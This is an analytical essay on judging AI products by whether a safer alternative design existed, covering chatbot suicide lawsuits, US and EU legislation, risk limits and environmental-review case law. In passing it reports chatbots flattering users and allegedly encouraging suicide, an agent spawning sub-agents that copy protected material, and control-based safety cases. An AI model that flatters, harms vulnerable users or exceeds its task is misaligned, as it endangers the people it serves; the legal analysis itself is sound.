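California uses both a consumer expectations test and a risk-benefit test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can rely on consumer expectations, or she can show that the design caused her injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In weighing them, the jury considers whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the state's supreme court limited the consumer expectations test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. The largest group of lawsuits over ChatGPT is in California, so OpenAI may have to defend its design there even if the plaintiffs describe their alternatives in little detail.

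### Three texts on AI and defective design

The main proposal in Congress is the AI LEAD Act, *S. 2937* (2025), which Senator Dick Durbin introduced on 29 September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue over harm caused by AI systems. A claimant who alleges a defective design would have to prove that the developer could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative, and that omitting it made the product "not reasonably safe". This wording is nearly identical to the Restatement test.

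The bill is less clear about when a claimant has to meet that burden. It attaches the requirement to claims that the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design. A separate provision makes developers strictly liable, however careful they were, for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", and does not mention alternatives. A claimant suing under that provision could argue that she does not have to show an alternative. The developer would reply that the requirement covers any claim that a design is unreasonably dangerous.

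Courts would judge the alternative as of the time of "sale or distribution", which protects developers from hindsight. A safety technique invented in 2027 could not make a 2025 model defective. But that date is hard to determine for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers and changes every few weeks under the same name. The bill does not specify whether each conversation counts as a new distribution or only the launch does. If each conversation counts, a developer has to keep up with safer designs for as long as it runs the model, but if only the launch counts, it can leave an outdated model running.

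The claimant does not have to show an alternative design if the product's design is "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not define the phrase, but the Restatement discusses a similar exception for products with little social value and a high degree of danger, such as an exploding cigar. A cigar that did not explode would be safer, but it would not work as a prank. An app built to make fake nude pictures of real people might qualify for the same reason. Without the exception, its developer could argue that no safer product would serve the same purpose.

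The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

Illinois state senator Rachel Ventura's bill SB 3502, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), also puts the burden on the plaintiff, who would have to prove that a "technologically feasible and practical alternative design" existed when the product left the developer's control, and that it would have lowered the risk without "significantly impairing the usefulness of the product" to its intended and legitimate users. This equivalence standard allows a small loss of performance. Under the bill, an alternative can also be a different method of development, including other training data, or a different form of release. A plaintiff could therefore argue that a company should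 have kept a model on its own servers instead of publishing the weights.

The Illinois bill would also reward a developer for studying alternatives. A court would presume a product is not defective if the company operating it had tested it, disclosed its risks, mitigated them as far as possible and "considered alternatives", among other conditions. The plaintiff could rebut the presumption, perhaps with the company's own study of a safer design it had rejected.

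The drafting needs work. Read literally, the bill requires the plaintiff to prove all three of careless design, inadequate warnings and a broken warranty, although most product liability law treats these as separate grounds. It also requires her to prove that the developer *did* account for foreseeable uses, which is presumably the reverse of what the drafters meant. Ventura introduced the bill on 5 February 2026, and it will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless the legislature passes it first.

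The Future of Life Institute's model bill, from July 2026, would declare frontier models to be products and leave courts to apply their state's existing law on defects, without adding its own alternative design requirement. Plaintiffs in states that follow the Restatement would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, while developers in California would have to justify their designs. Courts would also consider whether people could monitor and override the model, whether the developer had reasonable safeguards against misuse, and how thoroughly it had tested the model before release. Developers would have to keep records on these matters for six years, including records of any decision to release a model despite known risks. If the records were missing, the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. The bill is a template and has no legal force until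 a state legislature enacts it.

### What the chatbot cases have decided

The first major ruling concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of romantic conversations with chatbots playing *Game of Thrones* characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims go ahead on 21 May 2025. Judge Anne Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also found that Garcia had alleged enough to sue Google as a component maker.

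For product liability, Conway treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from its defects and not from "ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. This suits an alternatives test because it gives plaintiffs reason to focus on features that a company could have built differently. But Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury compared Character.AI with a safer version.

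The California cases have not reached that stage either. On 3 February 2026 the Superior Court of California, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), grouped twelve lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a judge was assigned to manage them. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, filed one of the lawsuits. OpenAI has answered that Raine's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions, as Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company's filings also describe ChatGPT as a service. If the court agrees, strict product liability may not apply.

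Later rulings have mostly been procedural. In April 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to halt a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had argued that the suit overlapped too much with a state case over the mother's death, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

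The number of cases keeps growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 and that private plaintiffs filed five more suits the same week. But the states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety and improperly collecting children's data, so they could win without showing that a safer design existed. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot developer passed over a reasonable alternative.

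Social media cases suggest how a trial might go. A California state court held that the platforms before it were not products but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. In March 2026 a jury in the state found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. A plaintiff can therefore lose the argument over whether something is a product and still persuade a jury that a careful company would have chosen another design. Lawyers suing OpenAI have prepared for this by alleging defective design under both strict liability and negligence in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

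Companies may pay even when their legal defences are good. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), writing from the defence side in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, write that a company can face costly discovery, bad publicity and pressure to settle even if it eventually wins. A post about Garcia's case on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, raises the possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Settlements also limit what other developers can learn, because they show that a lawsuit is expensive but not which design would have been safe enough.

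### The alternatives plaintiffs have proposed

The petition to coordinate the California cases lists five features of ChatGPT that the plaintiffs consider harmful. Each implies a different design.

| Feature the plaintiffs attack | Alternative it implies |
|---|---|
| Memory that stores intimate details | Memory that is off by default or excludes such details |
| Human-like mannerisms that suggest empathy | A plainer style, with reminders that the user is talking to software |
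| Flattery and agreement with the user's feelings | Training that rewards the model for challenging delusions |
| Pressure to continue the conversation | Replies that let a conversation end |
| Availability at all hours | Time limits or enforced breaks |

In her complaint, Garcia objected to similar features, including characters that stuttered, appeared to type and insisted they were real people. The Raines asked the court to order specific safeguards: age verification, parental controls, refusals that users could not talk their way around, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and alerts to parents when a child expressed suicidal thoughts.

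Some of these alternatives are clearly feasible. The Raines allege that OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm. If so, OpenAI would only have had to connect its existing detector to the chat to cut off those conversations. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, and Character Technologies barred minors from open-ended chats that November. Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use such later changes to prove that the earlier design was defective, but California courts allow it in strict liability cases.

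It is harder to judge whether the alternatives are better overall. Memory makes an assistant more useful to most people. Ending a conversation might leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, and an alert could endanger a teenager whose parents are abusive. A jury would need evidence about all these effects, and the cases so far have produced little that is public.

### Tracing a harmful answer to a design choice

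A programmer can usually find the line of code that made an ordinary program misbehave, but nobody wrote a line telling a language model to encourage a suicide. The National Law Review suggests that generative AI may not fit the usual analysis of feasible alternatives for this reason, which gives developers an argument that makers of table saws do not have. The Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level," why a generative system produces one word and not another. The problem grows when AI agents act on their own, because each step makes it harder to connect the result to a human decision. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes an agent that receives a lawful request for a market report and creates other agents, which then copy protected material.

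But the alternative design test does not require anyone to explain why a model chose its words. The plaintiff has to show that another design would probably have prevented the harm, and an expert can test this by experiment. The expert gives both designs the conversation that led up to the harmful answer, many times over, and counts how often each responds dangerously. Call the two rates q(d) for the original and q(a) for the alternative. If the alternative never fails where the original would have succeeded, the chance that it would have avoided a given harmful answer is

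1 − q(a) / q(d)

In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the alternative design would more likely than not have prevented the harm, so the alternative has to cut the failure rate by more than half. If the original fails 8 times in 1,000 and the alternative 3 times, the chance that the alternative would have prevented a given failure is 62.5%. Courts have used similar arithmetic in cases about toxic chemicals.

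The experiment works best for a single exchange. The suicide lawsuits often involve months of conversation, and a user would have written different messages to a different chatbot. The expert also needs access to the original model, which the company may have retired. Even if the expert shows that the answer would have been different, that does not prove the person would have lived.

The objection has little force for safeguards outside the model, such as age checks and cut-offs, because these are ordinary software. Developers can sometimes trace a model's behaviour to its training as well. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had become too flattering, and attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company could restore the previous, less flattering version without understanding every step inside the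 model.

Legislators can also reduce what claimants must prove. Under the AI LEAD Act, a court could infer a defect without evidence of a specific one if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes did not fully explain it. The Future of Life Institute's bill would stop developers from arguing in their defence that a model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine how a system pursues goals, predicts consequences and applies safeguards, as evidence of its makers' choices. If legislators relax the proof too far, a court may hold a developer liable for a bad outcome that no available design would have prevented.

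### Harm on a scale no company could pay for

Even if proof were easy, lawsuits would not give developers enough reason to prevent a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a safer design lowers the probability of a harm of size H by Δp, and the company's wealth is W. The design is worth Δp × H to society, but when H is larger than W, it saves the company at most Δp × W.

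Suppose a company worth $500 billion could lower the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The change is worth $200 million to society but at most $50 million to the company, which can't lose more than it is worth. A company that cares only about liability will therefore not spend $100 million on it. If the company thinks plaintiffs would have only an even chance of proving their case, the change is worth at most $25 million to it. And if the catastrophe destroyed the courts or killed the potential plaintiffs, the company would owe nothing.

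In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The damages would reflect the larger risk, so the company would pay for the danger of a catastrophe while it still had the money. The proposal depends on smaller accidents that expose the same flaw, and there may not be any. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive awards should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, which would often be far too little to account for an unlikely but enormous loss.

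Courts can also issue injunctions ordering a company to change a product. The AI LEAD Act would let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General seek them against developers. For chatbots, where similar injuries recur, an injunction in the first successful case could prevent many later deaths. But the bill makes developers liable only if the product has already harmed the claimant, so no one could use it to stop a dangerous release before the first injury. State consumer protection laws often let attorneys general act earlier, but usually against deceptive or unfair conduct, and a company that is honest about a risky design may not have broken them. To cover catastrophic risks, a legislature would have to let someone sue over the danger before any injury. A judge would then be applying an alternatives test before harm, as a regulator would.

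## The case against a comparative test

Some critics reject an alternatives test, whether a regulator applies it before release or a judge applies it after harm. Many think it demands too much, because someone can always suggest another way to make a product safer. Others think it is too lenient, because the least risky way of meeting a need may still be intolerably dangerous.

### Reducing risk "as far as possible"

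The complaint that such duties have no stopping point arose in Europe over a requirement similar to the alternatives test. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. In the formula, that wording sets δ close to zero, so almost any reduction in risk counts, and puts no ceiling on κ, so no reduction is too expensive.

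Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this standard unworkable, largely because of what had happened with medical devices. EU law on devices uses the same phrase but adds that a manufacturer need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance between benefit and risk. The AI proposal left that definition out. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard for devices because it let manufacturers consider cost. The revised standard required them to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices then complained that nobody knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised their clients to keep weighing costs, but in a separate document.

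In practice, certifiers accepted "state of the art" precautions as proof that a company had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino suspect that "state of the art" means little more than what the industry already does. They point to Google, which announced that it would "recalibrate" its accepted level of AI risk to keep up with OpenAI. A rule that looks very strict could therefore let the largest companies set the acceptable level of risk.

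Opponents of a comparative test would rather use reasonableness, the standard that courts apply in negligence cases. Whether a precaution is required then depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what the precaution costs and how much it reduces the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would save lives, but few people would think it reasonable. The standard can also be stricter than a duty to reduce risk "as far as possible", because releasing a system is unreasonable if the remaining risk outweighs the benefits even after the developer has done everything it can.

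Under a reasonableness standard, a developer still has to consider what else it could have built. Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote the *Principles of European Tort Law*, a group of scholars' statement of common ground among national laws, which lists "the availability and the costs of precautionary or alternative methods" among the relevant factors. The argument therefore defeats an alternatives test with no limit on cost, but it allows one with moderate tolerances.

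As a compromise, the two authors suggest a standard that safety engineers call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company may refuse a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The earlier inequality for comparing designs can express this with one extra term, g, for how lopsided the trade has to be before the company may refuse. The company must adopt the alternative if

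g × L × [R(d) − R(a)] ≥ [P(d) − P(a)] + [C(a) − C(d)]

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, g is 1. During the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, British safety regulators suggested values from 2 for low risks to the public up to 10 for high ones. With g at 1, the $4 million safety improvement in the earlier example was worth paying for only if the catastrophe would cost more than $200 billion. Raising g to 10 lowers that threshold to $20 billion. Fraser and Bello y Villarino like the idea of raising g with the size of the risk, because some of the dangers from AI are very unlikely but extremely grave.

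### The final text of Article 9

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines the competing drafts. Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce identified risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. That phrase comes from the European Parliament's draft, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino had preferred to the Commission's. The duty covers only risks that a developer can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design or by providing technical information. This limit comes from the draft of the Council, which represents the member states. The Parliament had most wanted the word "reasonably" in the requirement that the remaining risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", but the negotiators left it out.

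The supporters of reasonableness got much of what they wanted, but the Act leaves standards bodies and courts to decide how much a developer has to spend. A technically feasible design can be ruinously expensive. A bank might argue that it could refuse such a design because Article 9 also calls for "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the Act's requirements. A regulator might reply that feasibility does not depend on price.

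Article 9 comes closest of the Act's provisions to a substantive alternatives test, since a regulator could use a feasible, safer design as evidence that a developer had not done enough to reduce risk. It covers systems for purposes the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit and policing. General-purpose models fall under separate rules.

### Cost, delay and lawsuits

Even a test with moderate tolerances could be expensive to pass. κ caps the cost of adopting an alternative, but not the cost of looking for one. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $5 million a day, and a review of alternatives delays its release by 60 days. The developer loses $300 million in sales even if the review finds no suitable alternative. If the model is good at finding drugs or software flaws, the delay could also lead to deaths.

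Many supporters of lighter regulation make this argument about safety rules in general. In July 2026, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced a bipartisan bill on frontier models and quoted a supporter who wanted people to build new technologies rather than deal with "unnecessary federal red tape". An earlier draft from Congress would have had licensed private auditors check developers for safety hazards. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". Those auditors would have examined the models a company had built, and an alternatives test might also require them to consider models it had not built.

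Lawyers could dispute each part of the test, including what the product is for, which alternatives count and how much performance a user should have to give up. Rival companies would have a reason to join in. Makers of substitute chemicals can already tell EU authorities that their product makes a competitor's unnecessary, and a company with a slower but safer model could make the same case against a faster one. A large developer can pay for years of such disputes, but a start-up may not be able to, so the rule could entrench the companies it was meant to restrain.

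The Trump administration argues that disparate impact liability unfairly treats an employer as a wrongdoer because of a statistical gap, even if the employer gave everyone the same chance and meant no harm. To avoid lawsuits, the employer has to watch the racial results of its decisions and adjust them until the gap closes. In the administration's view, that means treating people differently because of their race, which is unfair to whoever loses out and violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

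*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is a good example of the pressure the administration has in mind. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam and discarded the results after no Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city said it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that New Haven had discriminated by race, partly because it had no strong evidence that an equally valid exam with a smaller disparity was available.

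But the Court also left employers free to consider an exam's racial effects while designing it. A bank that compares credit models during development is arguably in the same position. Most other AI risks don't raise the constitutional problem, because a company that picks the model less likely to help a bomb-maker is not sorting anyone by race. The complaint about blame is harder to dismiss, because a developer could follow every published safety standard and still lose a lawsuit when an expert finds a slightly safer design. This is a stronger argument against damages after the fact than against a review before release, which decides only which version the company may sell.

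A legislature could address most of the complaints about cost and delay by limiting the candidates to designs that already exist, raising δ, and exempting models that pose little risk. These choices would also let more avoidable risks through, and would not satisfy someone who thinks officials should have no say in product design unless a product is plainly dangerous.

### When the least risky design is still too dangerous

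An alternatives test sets no maximum level of risk, so it cannot stop a dangerous model when no safer design would meet the same need. People who expect AI to become capable of killing large numbers of people reject the test for this reason and would prefer an absolute limit.

Two invented cases show how much the two approaches can differ. In both, a regulator would give up to 2 percentage points of performance (ε) and $1 million (κ) for a safer design, and ignores reductions in risk smaller than 1 in 100,000 a year (δ). A separate limit forbids any model with more than a 10 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. One company has a model that designs vaccines, and the only alternative is a version trained without detailed data on viruses. Another has a customer-service agent that can write and run its own code, and the alternative is the same agent without that ability. Neither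 alternative costs more than the original.

| | Vaccine model | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, original | 80% | 90% |
| Tasks completed, alternative | 35% | 90% |
| Yearly risk, original | 100 in 100,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| Yearly risk, alternative | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Alternatives test | Passes | Fails |
| Absolute limit | Fails | Passes |

The vaccine model's 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe every year is ten times the limit, but the model passes the alternatives test because the safer version cannot do the job. The customer-service agent fails the test despite being well within the limit, because its ability to run code quadruples the risk without helping customers.

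Much of the campaign for stricter federal law aims for limits set by the government. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked for mandatory independent evaluations and for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" written by the government rather than by AI companies. A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Someone who believes that no company could control such a system would see no point in comparing two versions of it.

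Licensing restricts when a system can be sold. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would keep advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria under a Department of Energy programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Other proposals would let developers go ahead but give the government power to intervene. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

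A safety case argues that a system is safe enough for a particular use by breaking that claim into smaller ones and supporting each with tests or analysis. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI developer could build one. The developer might argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, or that the model could cause one but the company's controls would stop it. If safety cases were required, a developer that could not support such an argument would not be allowed to release its model. This requirement appeals to people who think nobody can quantify the risk, because the developer bears the consequences of the uncertainty.

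The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and check it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had completed a safety case for that type of aircraft not long before. An official review found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Supporters of the weaker duty concede that an alternatives analysis can go wrong in the same way.

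### Current rules and bills on frontier models

The rules on frontier models mostly rely on limits, although many let developers choose them. None of the major rules in force requires a developer to consider whether a less risky design would meet the same need, and the federal bills do not appear to either.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. Developers must then follow the framework and report on new models when they release them. The law has no clause on alternative designs, so a framework could satisfy it without mentioning them, provided that it covered the required topics.

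The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more demanding. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to define levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and proceed with a model only if its risks are within those levels. They must also give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for proceeding, similar to a safety case. The code lists precautions to consider, including filtering the training data and holding back the weights at first. Signatories must choose precautions that make the risk acceptable, but they don't have to choose the safest design that would meet the same need.

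The code contains one comparison between models. A developer can skip some of the testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. This is meant to save work, and a developer whose model is riskier only has to do the full testing. A requirement in the annexes of the AI Act is more useful for an alternatives test. Developers of general-purpose models must document their "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". An official who read that document might learn which safer options the company had rejected, but the requirement doesn't oblige the company to look for any.

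In Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In the version sent to committee, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a third kind of test, and it is lenient for a very useful model. A model with expected benefits worth $50 billion and expected catastrophic losses of $10 billion would pass, even if a $20 million design change would halve those losses. A jury weighing that change on its own would probably find the original design defective.

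The bill does not list alternative designs among the topics a developer's safety framework must cover. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This compares the model with a world in which it does not exist, so it does not show whether a different model would have been safer. Releasing the weights of an existing model could count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A regulator who wanted developers to compare forms of release could start with that requirement.

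Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version has no binding federal safety standards, and they contrast it with two stricter proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies, require models to meet government standards, and let officials limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, Maloy says that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use.

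Neither the announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions a duty to consider alternatives. An official with power to approve models or set standards could perhaps add one later. The Senate negotiators' draft of September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care usually means taking reasonable precautions, so a court applying it could also consider whether a safer design had been available.

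### The trouble with limits

A limit on risk works only as well as regulators can measure that risk. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of private auditors, says of today's most powerful models that we "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe". A real regulator assessing the vaccine model might be unable to distinguish a risk of 100 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, though it could probably find that the version trained without virus data was less helpful to someone making a weapon.

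Supporters of limits can reply that uncertainty is a reason to keep a model off the market, and that a safety case lets them act on it. But if nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, a demanding regulator would approve none, and an overworked one might accept weak arguments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a risk of lax approval in a plan for mandatory federal testing before release, because the testers could not block a model and the company could release it if they missed their deadline.

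Deciding where to set the limit is also a problem. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October 2026 that would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A threshold that lets officials act only when disaster is imminent leaves much avoidable risk in place, and a comparative test could reduce some of it.

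### Combining a limit with an alternatives test

A legislature can combine a comparative test with a fixed limit on risk, as British safety regulators have long done for industrial hazards. As a guideline, they treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public, whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million, they usually require no further reduction. Between those figures, a company has to reduce the risk until the expense and effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained, which means comparing its design with safer ones.

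The same structure for AI would use an upper limit U and a lower limit F:

- if R(d) > U, the developer may not release the model;
- if F < R(d) ≤ U, the developer may release it only if it passes an alternatives test;
- if R(d) ≤ F, the developer may release it without a comparison.

The upper limit, U, addresses the fear that a comparison would approve an intolerable model. The lower limit, F, partly addresses the complaint about cost, since most chatbots and coding tools would need no alternatives analysis. Because regulators cannot measure R(d) well, they would have to rely on tests of dangerous capabilities. A model that gave no real help with weapons or cyberattacks would fall below F, and one that could guide a novice through building a biological weapon would be above U unless the company had very strong safeguards. Regulators would still often misclassify models near either limit,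 and developers would have a strong incentive to get their models classed just below F.

If F were 1 in 100,000, the customer-service company could sell its agent only if the agent couldn't run code. The vaccine company could not offer its model to the general public. It could still try giving access only to vetted laboratories, but it would have to persuade the regulator that this cut the risk by at least nine-tenths. It would then have to compare that arrangement with any safer one that would serve the laboratories about as well.

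## How the "same need" is defined

Whether a safer arrangement would serve the vaccine laboratories about as well depends on how someone defines their need. A less dangerous model might be enough if they need help designing vaccines, but only the original model will do if they need detailed answers to any question about viruses. The developer would prefer the second definition, and a regulator who accepted it would have no alternatives left to compare.

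### Purpose and need in environmental review

US courts have argued about such descriptions for decades, because an environmental impact statement has to begin with the project's purpose and need. In *The National Environmental Policy Act* (2010), the law professor Daniel Mandelker gives the example of a bypass around a city. If the agency says the city needs another road around it, the agency can limit the comparison to different roads. If the agency says the metropolitan area needs better transportation, it also has to consider public transit and other ways to improve traffic flow.

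The leading case on how much freedom an agency has to define the need involved Burlington Air Express, a cargo airline flying out of an old hangar in Fort Wayne, Indiana. The airline looked at 17 sites in four states and chose the airport at Toledo, Ohio. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve the expansion there, and its impact statement examined only two options in depth: approving the plan or doing nothing. Residents sued, arguing that the airline needed a permanent hub, that Fort Wayne could provide one, and that the FAA should have studied that option.

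The residents lost this argument. In *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey* (1991), Judge Clarence Thomas, who was soon to join the Supreme Court, wrote that "the goals of an action delimit the universe of the action's reasonable alternatives." The FAA had defined its goal as helping to launch a cargo hub in Toledo to revive the local economy, which had lost more than 7,000 jobs. An airport in Indiana could not do that. Thomas held that an agency should consider the applicant's goals and any that Congress has expressed, and that judges should accept the resulting definition if it is reasonable. A definition would be unreasonable if it were so narrow that only one option could satisfy it, or so broad that the options were endless.

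An earlier decision by another appeals court had told agencies to look for other ways to achieve the "general goal" of a project. Thomas objected that nobody had explained how to tell a general goal from a specific one, or who should do it. This is a good objection, because a project's goal can be described in several ways. Burlington wanted a hub in Toledo, but it also wanted a hub in the Midwest and, more generally, a way to deliver packages overnight. Each description is accurate, but the broader ones bring in more alternatives, so judges who choose among them are deciding what the project is for.

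The definition of the need also decided the part of the Toledo case that fell under a substantive law. The Transportation Department may not approve a project that uses a public park if there is a "prudent and feasible alternative". The FAA conceded that noise from night flights would amount to using a campground in a nearby park, and it agreed to move the campground. Thomas criticised the agency for conflating the two statutes, but he accepted that the project's transportation goal was to give the Toledo area a modern cargo hub, so Fort Wayne again did not qualify as an alternative.

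*Defining the Scope of Alternatives in an EIS After Citizens Against Burlington* (Kirsch and Rippy, 1991) says the decision appeared to narrow the alternatives that agencies must consider when they issue permits. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which had written the "general goal" decision, declined to follow Thomas in a case about Marion, Illinois. The city wanted to dam a creek to make a lake that would supply water to both Marion and a neighbouring rural water district. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had to approve the dam, studied only ways of supplying both from a single source.

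In *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*, Judge Cudahy (1997) warned that an agency could evade the law by contriving "a purpose so slender as to define competing 'reasonable alternatives' out of consideration". The city of Marion and the water district both needed water, but not necessarily from the same lake. Marion could perhaps have connected its treatment plant to a pipeline seven miles away that carried water from an existing lake. Cudahy admitted that a single new reservoir might well be the best solution, but the Corps had never checked whether it was. The Corps also could not rely on Marion's contract to sell water to the district, because a private agreement could not limit the public's interest in the environment. The court cancelled the permit eight years after Marion first proposed the dam.

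Cudahy's opinion contains a partial answer to Thomas's question. The agency still defines the need, but it has to show that a feature of the definition matters if that one feature excludes a whole class of plausible options. Cudahy also quoted the dissenting judge in the Toledo case, who wanted agencies to be somewhat sceptical of "self-serving statements from a prime beneficiary of the project".

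An agency can also narrow the options by building a forecast into its definition of the need. The Forest Service planned new visitor facilities at the Mendenhall Glacier, near Juneau, Alaska, and compared six designs with doing nothing. All six assumed that visits would grow by 2% a year. They differed mainly in their facilities and in whether they planned for 15, 20 or 30 years of growth. Planning for 30 years would raise the visitor centre's capacity from about 545,000 visits a season to 999,000. A neighbouring property owner sued, and the federal district court in Alaska agreed that the forecast had narrowed the options too far (*Miller v. U.S. Forest Service*, 2025).

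The Forest Service had argued that the growth rate was a fact. Judge Sharon Gleason called it a policy choice, since visits could rise that far only if the Service issued more permits to tour companies. The law required the Service to manage the area for recreation, and a plan that admitted fewer people might have given them a better visit. Gleason contrasted the case with one in which the FAA had defined the need for an airport terminal as meeting passenger demand. Congress had already declared that artificial limits on airport capacity were against the public interest, so the FAA had based its definition on a statute.

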